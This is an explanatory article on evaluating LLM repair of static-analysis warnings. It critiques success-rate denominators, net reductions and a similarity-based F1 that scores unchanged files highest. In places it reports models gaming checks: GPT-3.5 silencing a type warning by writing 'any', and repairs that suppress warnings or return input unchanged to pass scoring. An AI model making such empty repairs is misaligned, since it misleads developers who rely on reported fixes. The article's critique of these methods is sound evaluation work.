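# How large language models are evaluated at repairing static-analysis warnings: success rates, precision and recall

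## What a static-analysis warning is and what can be counted when a model repairs one

A static analyser is a program that checks source code against a set of rules without running the code. SonarQube, from SonarSource, and CodeQL, from GitHub, are two well-known examples. Developers use them to find mistakes before users or attackers do, and one scan of a large codebase can return hundreds of warnings. Fixing these by hand is slow, so developers now also pass them to large language models and ask for repaired code. How well the models appear to do depends a good deal on what the evaluator counts as a repair.

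### Rules, warnings and categories

A static-analysis warning is a single report that code breaks a rule at a given place. A rule is a coding standard or practice. SonarSource's *SonarQube glossary* calls a warning an issue, and other tools use the terms alert, alarm or violation.

SonarQube has traditionally sorted its rules into four issue categories, using the questions given in SonarSource's *SonarQube rules*. A bug is code that is demonstrably wrong or more likely wrong than not. A vulnerability is code that an attacker could exploit. A security hotspot is security-sensitive code that a person has to review to determine whether it is a problem. Anything else is a code smell, which is usually code that works but is harder to maintain than it should be.

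Comparing two Java strings with `==` is a typical bug. The operator tests whether two variables point to the same object in memory, so it can return false for two strings with identical characters, as GitHub's *Reference equality test on strings* explains. CodeQL and SonarQube both have rules against this. A ticket from Apache's JSPWiki project links to a list of SonarQube's warnings under the type "bug".

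```java
if (status == "paid") ship(order);         // warning
if ("paid".equals(status)) ship(order);    // repaired
```

SQL injection is the standard example of a vulnerability. SonarSource's public catalogue of rules, *Java static code analysis*, has a rule against database queries that include uncleaned user input. If the input isn't cleaned, someone can change what the query does by typing a fragment of SQL into a form.

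```java
// warning
st.executeQuery("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name='" + name + "'");

// repaired: the database treats the input as data only
var q = conn.prepareStatement("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name=?");
q.setString(1, name);
q.executeQuery();
```

A private field that nothing in its class uses is a code smell. The program gives the right results with or without it.

```java
class Invoice {
    private int discount = 5;              // warning: never used
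    int total(int net) { return net + 20; }
}
```

The categories differ greatly in size. In *CodeCureAgent*, Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) ran SonarQube with its default rules on 132 open-source Java projects and obtained 95,083 warnings. Code smells made up 95.4% of them, bugs 3.0%, security hotspots 1.5% and vulnerabilities 0.1%. If a model is tested on a random sample of such warnings, its overall success rate will be close to its success rate on code smells, and failing on every vulnerability would lower the overall rate by only about 0.1 percentage points.

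The labels are also less firm than they look. SonarQube's catalogue lists dereferencing a null pointer (using a reference that points to nothing) as a bug, although SonarSource notes there that the resulting exception might let an attacker bypass security measures. According to SonarSource's *Overview*, version 8.9 of the server put the question about wrong code before the one about attackers. The current documentation for the cloud product reverses that order. An upgrade can also change a rule's type, but warnings the rule has already raised keep the old type.

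SonarSource is phasing out security hotspots because, according to Alex's post on its forum, *Moving Security Hotspots to Security Issues*, most users had not understood how a hotspot differed from an issue and nobody else in the industry used the term. From version 2026.5, the rules that used to raise hotspots raise vulnerabilities or code smells, according to SonarSource's *LTA to LTA release notes*. The same version has three built-in rule sets per language, and new installations start with the smallest, according to SonarSource's *Release notes*. The number of vulnerabilities reported for the same code can therefore change with the analyser's version and rule set, so a study that reports counts by category needs to state both. SonarSource now advises users to stop using types such as vulnerability and code smell, and to classify warnings by their effect on security, reliability and maintainability.

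### Why analysers raise false positives

A false positive is a warning about code that does not need fixing. An analyser that looks for faults in how programs behave has to report some that cannot happen, miss some real ones, or both. This follows from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, such as never dereferencing a null pointer.

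Designers who want an analyser to miss as few bugs as possible choose over-approximation, which means the analyser treats more paths through the program as possible than the program can really take. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, add that analysers simplify features such as external libraries and pointer aliasing (two names for one place in memory), so their model of the program differs from its real behaviour. They collected 433 warnings of three common bug types from the advertising software of the Chinese company Tencent, whose developers and reviewers had judged each one. Of these, 328 (76%) were false, and a warning took 10 to 20 minutes to inspect. SonarSource sets much stricter targets for a different analyser, with no false positives for bugs and code smells and more than 80% true positives for vulnerabilities, but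 it does not present these figures as measurements.

Other false positives come from gaps in a rule. The rule on unused private fields does not account for reflection, which lets a Java program access its own fields at run time, so SonarSource warns that the rule will flag fields used only in that way. Joos and colleagues found a similar case in which Lombok, an add-on library, generated the code that used the field. Deleting the field, as the rule's documentation recommends, would have broken the program. A model that leaves such code alone is correct, but an evaluation that counts warnings removed will record a failure.

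### From scan to re-scan

In most evaluations, the analyser scans the code, a script turns its warnings into a prompt, the model returns changed code (the revision), and the analyser scans the revision. Abtahi and Azim (2025), in *Augmenting Large Language Models with Static Code Analysis*, extracted the file, line, message and type of each SonarQube warning. One warning was for line 361 of a JavaScript test file, with the message "Remove this commented out code" and the type "code smell". They put the complete file and all its warnings into one request, and asked for the complete file back.

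Joos and colleagues instead handled one warning at a time and gave the model seven pieces of information, including the rule's identifier and the exact version of the project. Their model could also search the rest of the code, which matters for a warning such as "make this field private", where the repair means changing every other file that uses the field.

A model's edits can change a warning's line number between the original scan and the re-scan. If a model inserts ten lines at the top of a file, an untouched warning on line 82 moves to line 92, and a comparison by line number would count one warning as repaired and one as introduced. Joos and colleagues therefore track how each line shifts, but their method still counts an old warning as new when the model moves the offending line itself. An evaluator can avoid matching warnings by subtracting the total after the revision from the total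 before, but this gives only the net reduction, not the separate numbers of repaired and introduced warnings.

### Checks on a revision, from weak to strong

A vanished warning is one of several tests that an evaluator can apply.

| Check | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The file parses | The text is valid code in its language | Nearly everything, including the original fault |
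| The target warning is gone | The analyser no longer finds the pattern there | The model deleted a feature, or added a suppression (a comment or annotation that silences the warning) |
| No new warning appears | The model did not trade one known problem for another | Faults that no rule covers |
| The project builds | The change fits the rest of the code | Behaviour at run time |
| The tests pass | The behaviour under test is intact | Behaviour that no test exercises |
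| A reviewer accepts it | A person read the change and found it right | Whatever the reviewer overlooked |
| An exploit no longer works | A known attack fails on the revised program | Variants of the attack, and ordinary functions that broke |
| A developer merges it | Someone responsible for the project wants the change | Faults that surface later |

The order is approximate. An exploit test and a reviewer catch different mistakes, and a developer may merge a change that raises a new warning or reject a correct change for reasons of taste. A repair can also pass a lower check and fail a higher one. Joos and colleagues describe a public field called `_number` that the analyser flags because it should be private. A model could remove that warning by making the field private and adding methods called `get_number` and `set_number`, but this would raise two new warnings because both names break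 SonarQube's naming convention.

Microsoft's *Copilot Evaluation Harness* (Agarwal, Jang and colleagues, February 2024), now of historical interest, shows how much can go wrong with only the first three checks. It tested coding assistants inside an editor, and one task was to fix warnings from analysers such as ESLint for JavaScript and Pylint for Python. The paper first counts a fix as successful if the file still parses and the warning has gone "without introducing any other errors". Later, it instead requires that the file parse and the number of warnings strictly fall.

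The two tests can give different results. For example, a file might have five warnings. A revision that removes the target and two others but introduces one new warning passes the second test, because the total falls to three, and fails the first. A revision that leaves the target in place but removes a neighbouring warning also passes the second test.

Agarwal and colleagues report that GPT-4 fixed 74% of the Python cases, 81% of the JavaScript, 75% of the TypeScript and 58% of the C#. GPT-3.5 fixed 68%, 74%, 75% and 65%, respectively. On TypeScript, however, only 74% of GPT-3.5's files were syntactically correct. If every fix has to parse and both percentages have the same denominator, the fix rate cannot be higher than that, even with ordinary rounding. Either the denominators differ or the scoring departed from the written definition.

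Agarwal and colleagues describe a TypeScript warning that a parameter implicitly has the type `any`, meaning that the compiler will not check how the code uses it. GPT-3.5 removed the warning by writing `any` explicitly, which left the parameter unchecked. GPT-4 tried to name the real type but chose one that was not valid there, and failed. Agarwal and colleagues judged that both answers should have failed, and they frequently saw this pattern among the cases where only GPT-3.5 passed. GPT-4 still fixed more warnings of this kind (79%, against 64% for GPT-3.5), but an unknown part of both figures consists of such empty repairs. The harness could build the projects and run their tests, and it used tests to score newly generated code, but its definition of a successful fix does not include them.

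### Plausible fixes, correct fixes and the unit of counting

Researchers distinguish plausible fixes from correct ones. A plausible fix passes whatever automatic checks a study uses. A correct fix removes the problem and keeps the intended behaviour, as judged by a careful human or a stronger test. The checks for plausibility differ between studies. Joos and colleagues require that the project builds, that the target warning is gone with no new one in its place, and that the test suite passes. In a study that only re-scans the code, the explicit `any` counts as a plausible fix. The standard for correctness also varies, depending on the judge. Joos and colleagues had one author inspect the changes and discussed unclear cases among themselves. This reasonably saves effort, but it doesn't measure how often a second judge would have disagreed.

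A success rate also depends on the unit counted. Suppose three files contain eight, one and one warnings, and a model repairs four of the eight and both of the single warnings. It has repaired six of ten warnings (60%) and cleared two of three files (67%). If all the changes go into one pull request (a set of changes that a developer accepts or rejects as a whole), the rate is either 0% or 100%. If the model also introduced two new warnings, the total falls from ten to six, a net reduction of 40%.

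Runs can also be counted, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a model repairs a warning in three runs out of five, its success rate is 60% by run, but 100% by warning if one success is enough. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one of them cannot tell how many runs succeeded.

### Precision, recall and F1

Many studies report precision, recall and F1 beside a success rate or in place of one. The three measures come from classification, where each item has a true label and a classifier guesses it. Let TP (true positives) be the items that the classifier marks as positive and that really are, FP (false positives) those it marks wrongly, and FN (false negatives) the real positives it misses. Then:

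- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of the classifier's positive predictions that are right, and recall is the share of the real positives that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, so it is low if either is low.

Of the 433 Tencent warnings, 105 are real faults and 328 are false positives. A developer who treats every warning as real has a recall of 100%, a precision of 105/433, or 24%, and an F1 of 39%. A model that marked 100 of the warnings as real and was right about 80 of them would have a precision of 80%, a recall of 80/105, or 76%, and an F1 of 78%. Recall here covers only the faults that the analyser reported, not those it missed, whose number is usually unknown. Perhaps for that reason, CodeQL labels its rules by precision alone. *Query classification and display*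 defines precision by the formula above and grades it from low to very high. The rule on comparing strings has the grade "medium".

Classification can be scored this way because each warning is labeled real or false before the classifier answers. Repair has no such label. The model returns changed code, several different changes may be equally good, and it is not obvious whether a "positive" should be a changed line, a fault or a whole patch. Each study therefore has to define its own true positive, and the definitions differ widely. Precision measures how closely the revised file resembles the original in one study, and how many of the model's edits the fix needed in another.

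Precision and recall come closest to their meaning in classification when whole patches are counted. Suppose that a model receives 100 warnings and proposes patches for 60, of which 45 are correct. Precision is 45/60, or 75%, and recall is 45/100, or 45%. A wrong patch counts as both a false positive and an unrepaired warning, so the model can raise its precision by declining the cases it would get wrong. Both figures also depend on how the study defines a correct patch. If a patch only has to make the warning disappear, and 55 of the 60 do, precision rises to 92% and recall to 55%.

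## GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o on 7,599 SonarQube warnings: how the success rates were computed

Abtahi and Azim judged repairs only by scanning the code again with SonarQube. They used EIS, a project from the company Team Eagle that contains JavaScript, Python and Java code as well as configuration files. SonarQube initially found 7,599 warnings: 234 bugs, 61 vulnerabilities and 7,304 code smells. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the cheaper of the two models, attempted every warning first. Abtahi and Azim then scanned the result, gave the remaining warnings to GPT-4o, and scanned again.

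Both models are old. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026 as the date for removing GPT-3.5 Turbo from the company's API, and OpenAI plans to shut down the remaining versions of GPT-4o there on January 14, 2027. The percentages below are therefore a poor guide to current models. How Abtahi and Azim calculated them matters more, because anyone who runs a cheap model before an expensive one faces the same counting problems.

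### The counts behind the percentages

Abtahi and Azim ran the two steps four times, saving the revised files in a new folder each time: once for bugs, once for vulnerabilities, once for code smells, and once with all the warnings about a file in a single prompt. The table shows their counts and percentages recomputed from them. A few percentages differ from the published ones by a tenth of a point because Abtahi and Azim truncated decimals instead of rounding. The row that totals the three single-category runs is not in their paper.

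| Run | Warnings at the start | Removed by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Left for GPT-4o | Removed by GPT-4o | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs | 234 | 117 (50.0%) | 117 | 117 (100%) | 0 |
| Vulnerabilities | 61 | 59 (96.7%) | 2 | 2 (100%) | 0 |
| Code smells | 7,304 | 3,718 (50.9%) | 3,586 | 2,219 (61.9%) | 1,367 |
| Sum of these three | 7,599 | 3,894 (51.2%) | 3,705 | 2,338 (63.1%) | 1,367 |
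| All categories in one prompt | 7,599 | 3,259 (42.9%) | 4,340 | 2,186 (50.4%) | 2,154 |

The success rates are based on counts of warnings. Abtahi and Azim sometimes call these counts files, writing for example that GPT-3.5 Turbo revised 3,718 files. That cannot be right, because *WALL* (Abtahi and Azim, 2025), a later paper on a web application that packages the same procedure, states that the 7,599 warnings came from 563 files.

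The category names also cover less than they might suggest. The two papers print two examples of a vulnerability in the company's code. One is repaired by setting `automountServiceAccountToken` to false, and the other by limiting how much processor time a container may use. Each repair takes about one line in a configuration file. If most of the 61 vulnerabilities were like this, a rate of 97% is unsurprising, and it would not indicate how well the models repair something like SQL injection.

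### Why 61.9% and 50.9% do not compare the two models

The two models' success rates on code smells are not directly comparable because they have different denominators. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 50.9% is a share of all 7,304 code smells, while GPT-4o's 61.9% is a share of the 3,586 that GPT-3.5 Turbo had not fixed. Abtahi and Azim chart the two rates side by side and conclude that GPT-4o "consistently outperformed GPT-3.5 Turbo across all issue types". Dividing GPT-4o's fixes by all 7,304 would lower its rate to 30.4%, but that would be unfair to GPT-4o, which never received the rest. The 100% rate for vulnerabilities is based on two vulnerabilities, both fixed.

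The leftover warnings are probably also harder than the original set. If 60 of 100 warnings are easy and 40 are hard, a model that repairs all the easy ones and half the hard ones has a success rate of 80%. If an identical model then tries the 20 that remain, all of them hard, and also repairs half, its success rate is only 50%.

Difficulty does vary this much between SonarQube's rules. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Fixing Maintainability Issues in Real-World Projects* (Nunes, Nadi and colleagues, 2025) tested Copilot Chat and Llama 3.1 on 127 warnings from ten Java projects. In its best configuration, with worked examples in the prompt, Llama repaired 12 of 13 warnings about commented-out code but only 6 of 26 about overly complex methods and none of 10 about unused method parameters. A model that goes second will therefore receive few warnings about commented-out code and many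 about complex methods and unused parameters.

SonarQube's own estimates of repair time provide similar evidence. Gonçalves and Maia, in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Iterative LLM-Based Improvements* (2025), had models revise Java classes from the Apache Commons Lang library over several passes. The number of warnings fell by 59%, but their total estimated repair time fell by only 42%. The average remaining warning therefore had an estimated repair time about 40% longer than the average warning at the start. SonarQube's estimates are meant for human developers, so they only roughly indicate how hard a warning is for a model to fix.

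So GPT-4o's 61.9% may well understate how much better it was than GPT-3.5 Turbo. But it may also overstate the difference, because GPT-4o worked on files that had already had one attempt, and GPT-3.5 Turbo might have fixed some of its failures on another try. Averaged over the settings that Gonçalves and Maia tested on Commons Lang, warnings fell by 56% when a model had at most two passes and by 71% when the same model had at most five. Abtahi and Azim could have separated the benefit of a better model from the benefit of a second attempt by also giving the remaining warnings back to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they report no such run.

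The problem also arises outside code. In *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) discuss pairs of models in which an expensive one takes over what a cheap one cannot handle. They conclude that the expensive model's accuracy must be measured on the requests that reach it. In their test, the predicted accuracy was 98.92% and the observed accuracy was 97.95%, so errors were nearly twice as common as predicted.

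Abtahi and Azim's second dataset shows how misleading the comparison can be. For the WALL paper, they ran the procedure on the open-source project open-instruct, where SonarQube found 424 warnings: 21 bugs, 2 vulnerabilities and 401 code smells. GPT-3.5 Turbo removed 369 of the code smells (92.0%), and GPT-4o then removed 28 of the remaining 32 (87.5%). Under the June paper's method, the older, weaker model would have had the higher success rate. In WALL, Abtahi and Azim instead used the full denominator and credited GPT-4o with 397 of 401 (99%), including the 369 that GPT-3.5 Turbo had removed.

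None of these rates can be assumed to hold for another project. In the same dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo removed 50% of the bugs in EIS and 90% of those in open-instruct (19 of 21).

### A side test with the same warnings for both models

Abtahi and Azim ran one comparison with matching denominators, giving both models the same 30 warnings from each category. GPT-3.5 Turbo resolved 26 bugs, 28 vulnerabilities and 29 code smells, and GPT-4o resolved all 90 warnings.

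This is the right design, and it supports the claim that GPT-4o could do whatever GPT-3.5 Turbo could, at least on these 90 warnings. It is a poor measure of the gap between the models, because GPT-4o could not have scored higher. The sample was also much easier than the full project. GPT-3.5 Turbo resolved 87% of the sampled bugs, against 50% in the full run, and 97% of the sampled code smells, against 51%. If 30 code smells were drawn at random from the 7,304, the chance of getting at least 29 that GPT-3.5 Turbo removed in the full run would be less than one in a million. Either the sample was not random, or the task was different, perhaps because the prompts contained fewer warnings. The paper does not explain how the 30 were chosen.

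The WALL paper mentions preliminary tests on 350 warnings for the same purpose, but without results by category.

### Warnings removed, and warnings removed minus warnings added

All the counts in the large table are net reductions, even though Abtahi and Azim describe the warnings as resolved.

Suppose a file has 100 warnings and a model removes 80 of them but introduces 15 new ones. The gross reduction is 80%. The next scan finds 35 warnings, so the net reduction is 65%, the same as if the model had removed 65 and added none. In the bug run, GPT-3.5 Turbo may have removed 117 bugs and added none, or removed 150 and added 33. The final scans for bugs and for vulnerabilities are clearer because each found zero warnings in its category, so all the original warnings were gone and no new ones in that category remained.

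The net reduction in findings can be much smaller than the share of original findings a model removes, because repairs can introduce new ones. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had four Claude models write Python programs from 26 prompts, scanned the programs with the analysers CodeQL and Bandit, and had the models repair their own code. When Claude Opus 4.8 worked without the analysers' findings in its prompt, the average number of findings per program fell from 0.82 to 0.75, a net reduction of about 9%. But the 260 repairs also introduced 67 new findings, or 0.26 per program. Without these, the average would have dropped to about 0.49, which means the model removed roughly 40% of the original findings.

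Surikov attributes the small improvement to Opus 4.8 having the cleanest code to begin with. Under the same conditions, all four models added between 0.25 and 0.32 new findings per program, which is about a third of the starting total for Opus 4.8 but only a sixth for Haiku 4.5, which started at 2.03. A net percentage improvement therefore penalises a model that starts with fewer problems. It can even be negative. In Gonçalves and Maia's Commons Lang runs, for example, the most severe class of warnings rose by 1.25%.

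SonarQube can separate the two quantities by comparing the warnings in each file with those from the previous scan, according to SonarSource's *Issue management solution*. Two warnings match if they come from the same rule and the line has the same content, ignoring spaces. They also match if the rule, line number and message agree, and a further test covers blocks of code that have moved. SonarQube marks an old warning without a match as "Fixed" and counts a current one without a match as new.

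SonarSource notes in an older version of its documentation that "Fixed" also covers warnings in files that someone has removed, excluded or renamed. Abtahi and Azim saved the revised files in new folders and under new names, so they would have needed some care to use it.

### One category at a time, or everything in one prompt

Abtahi and Azim's main practical conclusion is that models do better with one category of warning at a time. Adding up their three separate runs gives 6,232 of 7,599 warnings removed (82.0%). With all the categories in one prompt, the total is 5,445 (71.7%).

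These totals measure different things, which gave the separate runs an advantage in the scoring. For the bug run, Abtahi and Azim report how many bugs remained in the bug folder, but not how many code smells or vulnerabilities it contained afterward. If GPT-3.5 Turbo repaired a bug by adding a badly named function, the repair counted as a success and the new code smell went unreported. In the run with everything in one prompt, the same edit would not have counted as a success, because it removed one warning and added another.

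The published counts are not enough to determine how large this effect was, but such side effects occur. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (2025), a study that repeatedly fed an analyser's warnings back to a model, repairs in one category could introduce problems in another, and 5% of the iterations added new security issues.

The separate runs also left up to three revised versions of the same file. A file that began with a bug, a vulnerability and a code smell would have three versions, one for each repair. Someone has to merge them to get a usable project, and edits to the same lines may conflict. Abtahi and Azim do not report merging the folders or scanning a merged project, so it is not known whether a version of EIS with only 1,367 warnings ever existed.

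The all-in-one run removed 492 fewer warnings in total than the code-smell run did by itself, even though the prompts in the two runs must have been nearly the same. Code smells made up 96% of the warnings, so the all-in-one run had only 295 extra warnings to deal with, about one for every two files. Mixing categories might cause a drop this large, but so might ordinary variation between runs, or new bugs and vulnerabilities that only the all-in-one scan would have counted. One reported run of each kind is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

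The all-in-one run may not have done worse than the separate runs. Abtahi and Azim state in the text that 1,058 warnings were left at the end of it, but their table implies 2,154, since GPT-4o started with 4,340 and removed 2,186. If 1,058 is correct, GPT-4o removed 3,282 warnings, the overall rate was 86.1%, and the all-in-one run did better than the separate runs. The table's counts and percentages agree with one another, which is some reason to prefer them, but nothing in the paper shows which figure is correct.

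The all-in-one run was cheaper, at $25.91 against $31.96. By the table's counts, both runs cost about half a cent per warning removed.

### Different totals for the same project in the WALL paper

In the text of the WALL paper, Abtahi and Azim report that GPT-3.5 Turbo revised 5,441 of the 7,599 warnings (71.6%) and that GPT-4o revised 6,495 (85.5%). The three categories in their table add up to lower totals of 3,894 (51.2%) for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 6,232 (82.0%) for GPT-4o.

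The June paper also gives 71.6% as the rate for both models together in the all-in-one run, where the count was 5,445. Perhaps a combined result was reported under one model's name. It would be a mistake to quote 71.6% as GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate on this project, since the category counts in both papers put it at 51.2%.

The WALL table also has a row for GPT-4o working alone on all the warnings, which the June paper lacked. If this row came from a separate run, it would solve the problem of the denominators. But its counts for EIS (234 bugs, 61 vulnerabilities and 5,937 code smells) are exactly the same as for the two models in sequence, and so are its counts for open-instruct (21, 2 and 397). The match means little for the bugs and vulnerabilities in EIS, because both methods removed all of them, whereas it would be a remarkable coincidence if two different procedures each removed exactly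 5,937 of the 7,304 code smells. One would get the same numbers by assuming that GPT-4o resolves everything GPT-3.5 Turbo resolves and adding what GPT-4o removed from the leftovers. However, the row has its own costs, which suggests that GPT-4o did receive at least some of these requests.

Running GPT-3.5 Turbo first and then GPT-4o cost less than using GPT-4o alone. On EIS the sequence cost $31.96 against $39.78, a saving of 19.7%. Abtahi and Azim write that the saving can reach 40%, but on open-instruct it was 75% ($2.62 against $10.65). The saving depends on how many files still have warnings after GPT-3.5 Turbo has run, because GPT-4o then runs on each of them. Each request contains the whole file, so sending one leftover warning can cost nearly as much as sending ten. In EIS, GPT-3.5 Turbo left almost half of the warnings, and running GPT-4o on these cost 55% as much as running it on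 every warning. In open-instruct only 34 warnings were left.

### What the scans could not detect

EIS came without tests, and neither paper reports building the project after the revisions. A person was supposed to inspect the revised files and correct any mistakes, using a tool that highlights changed lines and computes precision, recall and F1 from how much of each file stayed the same. Abtahi and Azim place this inspection after the scans, so the success rates include any revisions that the reviewer later had to correct. Abtahi and Azim do not report how many there were.

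One of the worked examples in their prompt shows how a revision could pass SonarQube's check and still fail. The rule in that example requires anything a user can click with a mouse to respond to the keyboard too.

```jsx
<div onClick={handleClick}>...</div>       // warning

<div onClick={handleClick} onKeyDown={handleKeyDown}
     tabIndex="0">...</div>                // repair shown to the model
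```

The warning disappears once the element has an `onKeyDown` attribute. If the model copies this pattern into a file with no `handleKeyDown` function, the page will fail when a browser tries to display it. A test that just loads the page would catch the error.

Nunes and colleagues' results give some idea of how much a re-scan alone could overstate the success rate. They compiled each project and ran its tests before scanning it again, and counted a warning as fixed only if the revision passed all three checks and introduced no new maintainability warning. Llama's best configuration fixed 57 of the 127 warnings, or 45%. Another 37 revisions did not compile and 18 failed a test. Nunes and colleagues did not scan those 55, so it is unclear how many would have removed the warning. If all of them had, an evaluation by re-scan alone would have reported 88%.

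## Precision, recall and F1 in the same study: a measure of how little the files changed

Besides success rates, Abtahi and Azim report average precision, recall and F1 for the revised files. These measure line similarity, meaning how much of the original file survives unchanged in the revised one. Precision is 100% in all four runs and F1 never falls below 94%, but these figures don't show that the edits were right, and the project has no tests to check them.

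Abtahi and Azim write that precision, recall and F1 give the percentage of changes in each file, and that a value close to 100% "indicates fewer changes". In the WALL paper, they add that a file with a high value "closely mirrors the original", which they take as a sign that its code had few problems to begin with.

The original file therefore takes the place of the true labels, even though it is the file that contains the faults.

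### Reconstructing the formula

Neither paper prints a formula, but the published averages narrow it down. The following reconstruction is an inference. Suppose that each line of the original file that survives is a true positive, each line that the model changed or removed is a false negative, and nothing ever counts as a false positive. Then:

- precision = TP / (TP + 0) = 100%, whatever the model does
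- recall (R) = the share of the original lines that survive
- F1 = 2R / (1 + R)

| Run | Precision | Recall | F1 as published | F1 from the formula | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs | 100% | 97% | 98.4% | 98.48% | 0.08 |
| Vulnerabilities | 100% | 98.8% | 99.25% | 99.40% | 0.15 |
| Code smells | 100% | 92.67% | 96.05% | 96.20% | 0.15 |
| All categories in one prompt | 100% | 90.06% | 94.24% | 94.77% | 0.53 |

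The constant precision of 100% is good evidence for the reconstruction. No file can score above 100%, so an average of 100% means every file scored 100%, apart from rounding. Some repairs have to add lines, such as one that sets a processor limit for a container, so added lines can't count as false positives.

The formula gives slightly more than the published F1 in every run because Abtahi and Azim calculated the metrics for each file and then took the mean. If one file keeps all its lines and another keeps 80%, their F1 scores are 100% and 88.9%, with a mean of 94.4%. Putting their mean recall of 90% into the formula gives 94.7%. The mean of the separate scores is always lower than the formula's result unless every file has the same recall. For bugs, rounding alone could account for the gap, because the published recall is a whole number.

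This check confirms how F1 relates to recall, but not exactly which lines count against recall. The WALL paper mentions added lines as part of the calculation. If these count as false negatives, precision is still 100% and the formula for F1 stays the same. The tool's source files, in a public GitHub repository linked from the paper, would be the place to check. Unclear metrics are common in related research. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025), a survey of models that review and revise code, found that 22 of 48 task-metric pairings appeared in only one paper each. It recommends that researchers state how they average a metric and publish the code that computes it.

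At least one file in the all-in-one run had a recall under 75%. If every file had reached 75%, an average recall of 90.06% would mean an average F1 of at least 94.3%, but the published F1 is 94.24%. By the same reasoning, at least one file in the vulnerability run had a recall under 70%, although the average there was 98.8%. A reviewer would most want to see these heavily changed files, and the averages don't show them.

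### Three revisions of a ten-line file

The following Java file breaks the rule against comparing strings with `==` on lines 5 and 8.

```java
class Order {
    String status;
    int net;
    boolean isPaid() {
        return status == "paid";           // warning
    }
    boolean isOpen() {
        return status == "open";           // warning
    }
}
```

Suppose one model returns the file unchanged. A second correctly replaces both comparisons with calls to `equals`. A third changes only line 5, to `return status != "paid";`, which keeps the faulty kind of comparison and also reverses its meaning.

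| Revision | Original lines kept | Precision | Recall | F1 | String warnings left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| Wrong change to one line | 9 of 10 | 100% | 90% | 94.7% | 2 |
| Correct repair of two lines | 8 of 10 | 100% | 80% | 88.9% | 0 |

The scores rank the untouched file first and the only working repair last. A model could have scored 100% in every column of the published table by returning every file unchanged.

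### The do-nothing test

A metric for repairs should give a poor score to a system that repairs nothing, but line similarity gives it the maximum. *Excision Score* (Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measure of edits to code or text should give a score of about zero to a system that returns its input unchanged.

Researchers have known for years that similarity scores are prone to this problem. *CodeXGLUE* (2021), a collection of tests for code models, included a baseline that returned the buggy code unchanged. The test scored outputs with BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of symbols an output shares with a reference, here the corrected code. On short Java functions, the baseline scored 78.06. The three trained models scored lower, between 76.76 and 77.42, although the best of them reproduced the corrected code exactly in 16.4% of cases and the baseline never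 did. *CodeXGLUE* used exact matches, not BLEU, for its overall ranking.

Shirafuji, Rahman and colleagues (2023), in *Program Repair with Minimal Edits Using CodeT5*, found the same with beginners' Python programs. Returning the faulty program unchanged scored 90.80 on BLEU, while an older type of neural network scored 88.67. Given 100 attempts at each program, that network produced at least one working repair for 62.58% of the programs, whereas returning them unchanged repaired none.

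Line similarity, as Abtahi and Azim use it, is more seriously flawed than BLEU. They compared the output with the faulty program, so any repair that alters or deletes a line must score lower than no repair at all. The two studies that used BLEU compared the output with a correct program, so a perfect repair could still get the top score.

A metric can pass the do-nothing test if it measures progress from the original toward a known repair. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* describes one such metric, EditProgress. If the original needs four edits to reach the correct version and the model's output still needs three, the model has made 25% progress. If edits are counted in lines, the correct repair of the ten-line file scores 100%, and both the untouched file and the wrong change score 0%. Such a metric needs a correct version of each file, which Abtahi and Azim did not have. The Precise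 Debugging Benchmark supplies known fixes, so its precision and recall are more meaningful.

The test is also useful for benchmarks that don't measure similarity. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, applied it to a benchmark of airline customer service. Some tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and the scoring counted an empty response to these as a success. An agent that always returned empty responses succeeded on 38% of the tasks and beat an agent based on GPT-4o. Some newer benchmarks publish the result of this test. In *MultiVerse* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools, an agent that sent one fixed reply and did nothing else succeeded on 0 of 397 tasks.

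### Why vulnerabilities score highest

Under the reconstruction, the score depends on the number of lines a model changes and the length of the file. Changing one line lowers recall by 10 percentage points in a ten-line file, but by 0.1 percentage points in a thousand-line file.

This is enough to explain the order of the runs. The vulnerability repairs that Abtahi and Azim print take about one line each, and vulnerabilities have the highest F1. The 7,304 code smells came from at most 563 files, so an affected file had about 13 or more on average. Some, such as "Remove this commented out code", can only be repaired by removing lines. A model that repaired every warning perfectly would probably still have a lower F1 on code smells than on vulnerabilities.

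Files from the all-in-one run should differ more from the originals than files from the bug run, and so have a lower F1, even if each repair is equally good, because they contain repairs from every category instead of only bugs. Abtahi and Azim nevertheless call F1 the accuracy of the generated files and cite it as evidence that models do better with one category at a time.

Failed repairs can also raise the score. If the models had repaired the 1,367 code smells they left in place, they would have changed more lines, and F1 would most likely have fallen.

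The same problem affects the results for retrieval. In a further run, Abtahi and Azim searched GitHub, Stack Overflow, SonarQube's community forum and Google for solutions to each warning and added what they found to the prompt. They report that this raised F1, "leading to more accurate and effective revisions". But a higher F1 only means that the models changed the files less, which may be because they made neater repairs or because they attempted fewer.

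Abtahi and Azim also report that success rates rose with retrieval, which makes the second explanation less likely. Removing more warnings while changing fewer lines is somewhat encouraging, but suppressing warnings with comments would produce the same result. The improvement in F1 therefore adds little without a check on what the edits did.

### Whether a high F1 shows reliability

A correct revision and an incorrect one can get the same F1 in this study. In the ten-line file, a model that repairs only line 5 and a model that reverses that line's meaning both change one line, and both get an F1 of 94.7%. The high F1 therefore doesn't confirm Abtahi and Azim's conclusion that the models, when given one category at a time, are "reliable tools for automated code revision".

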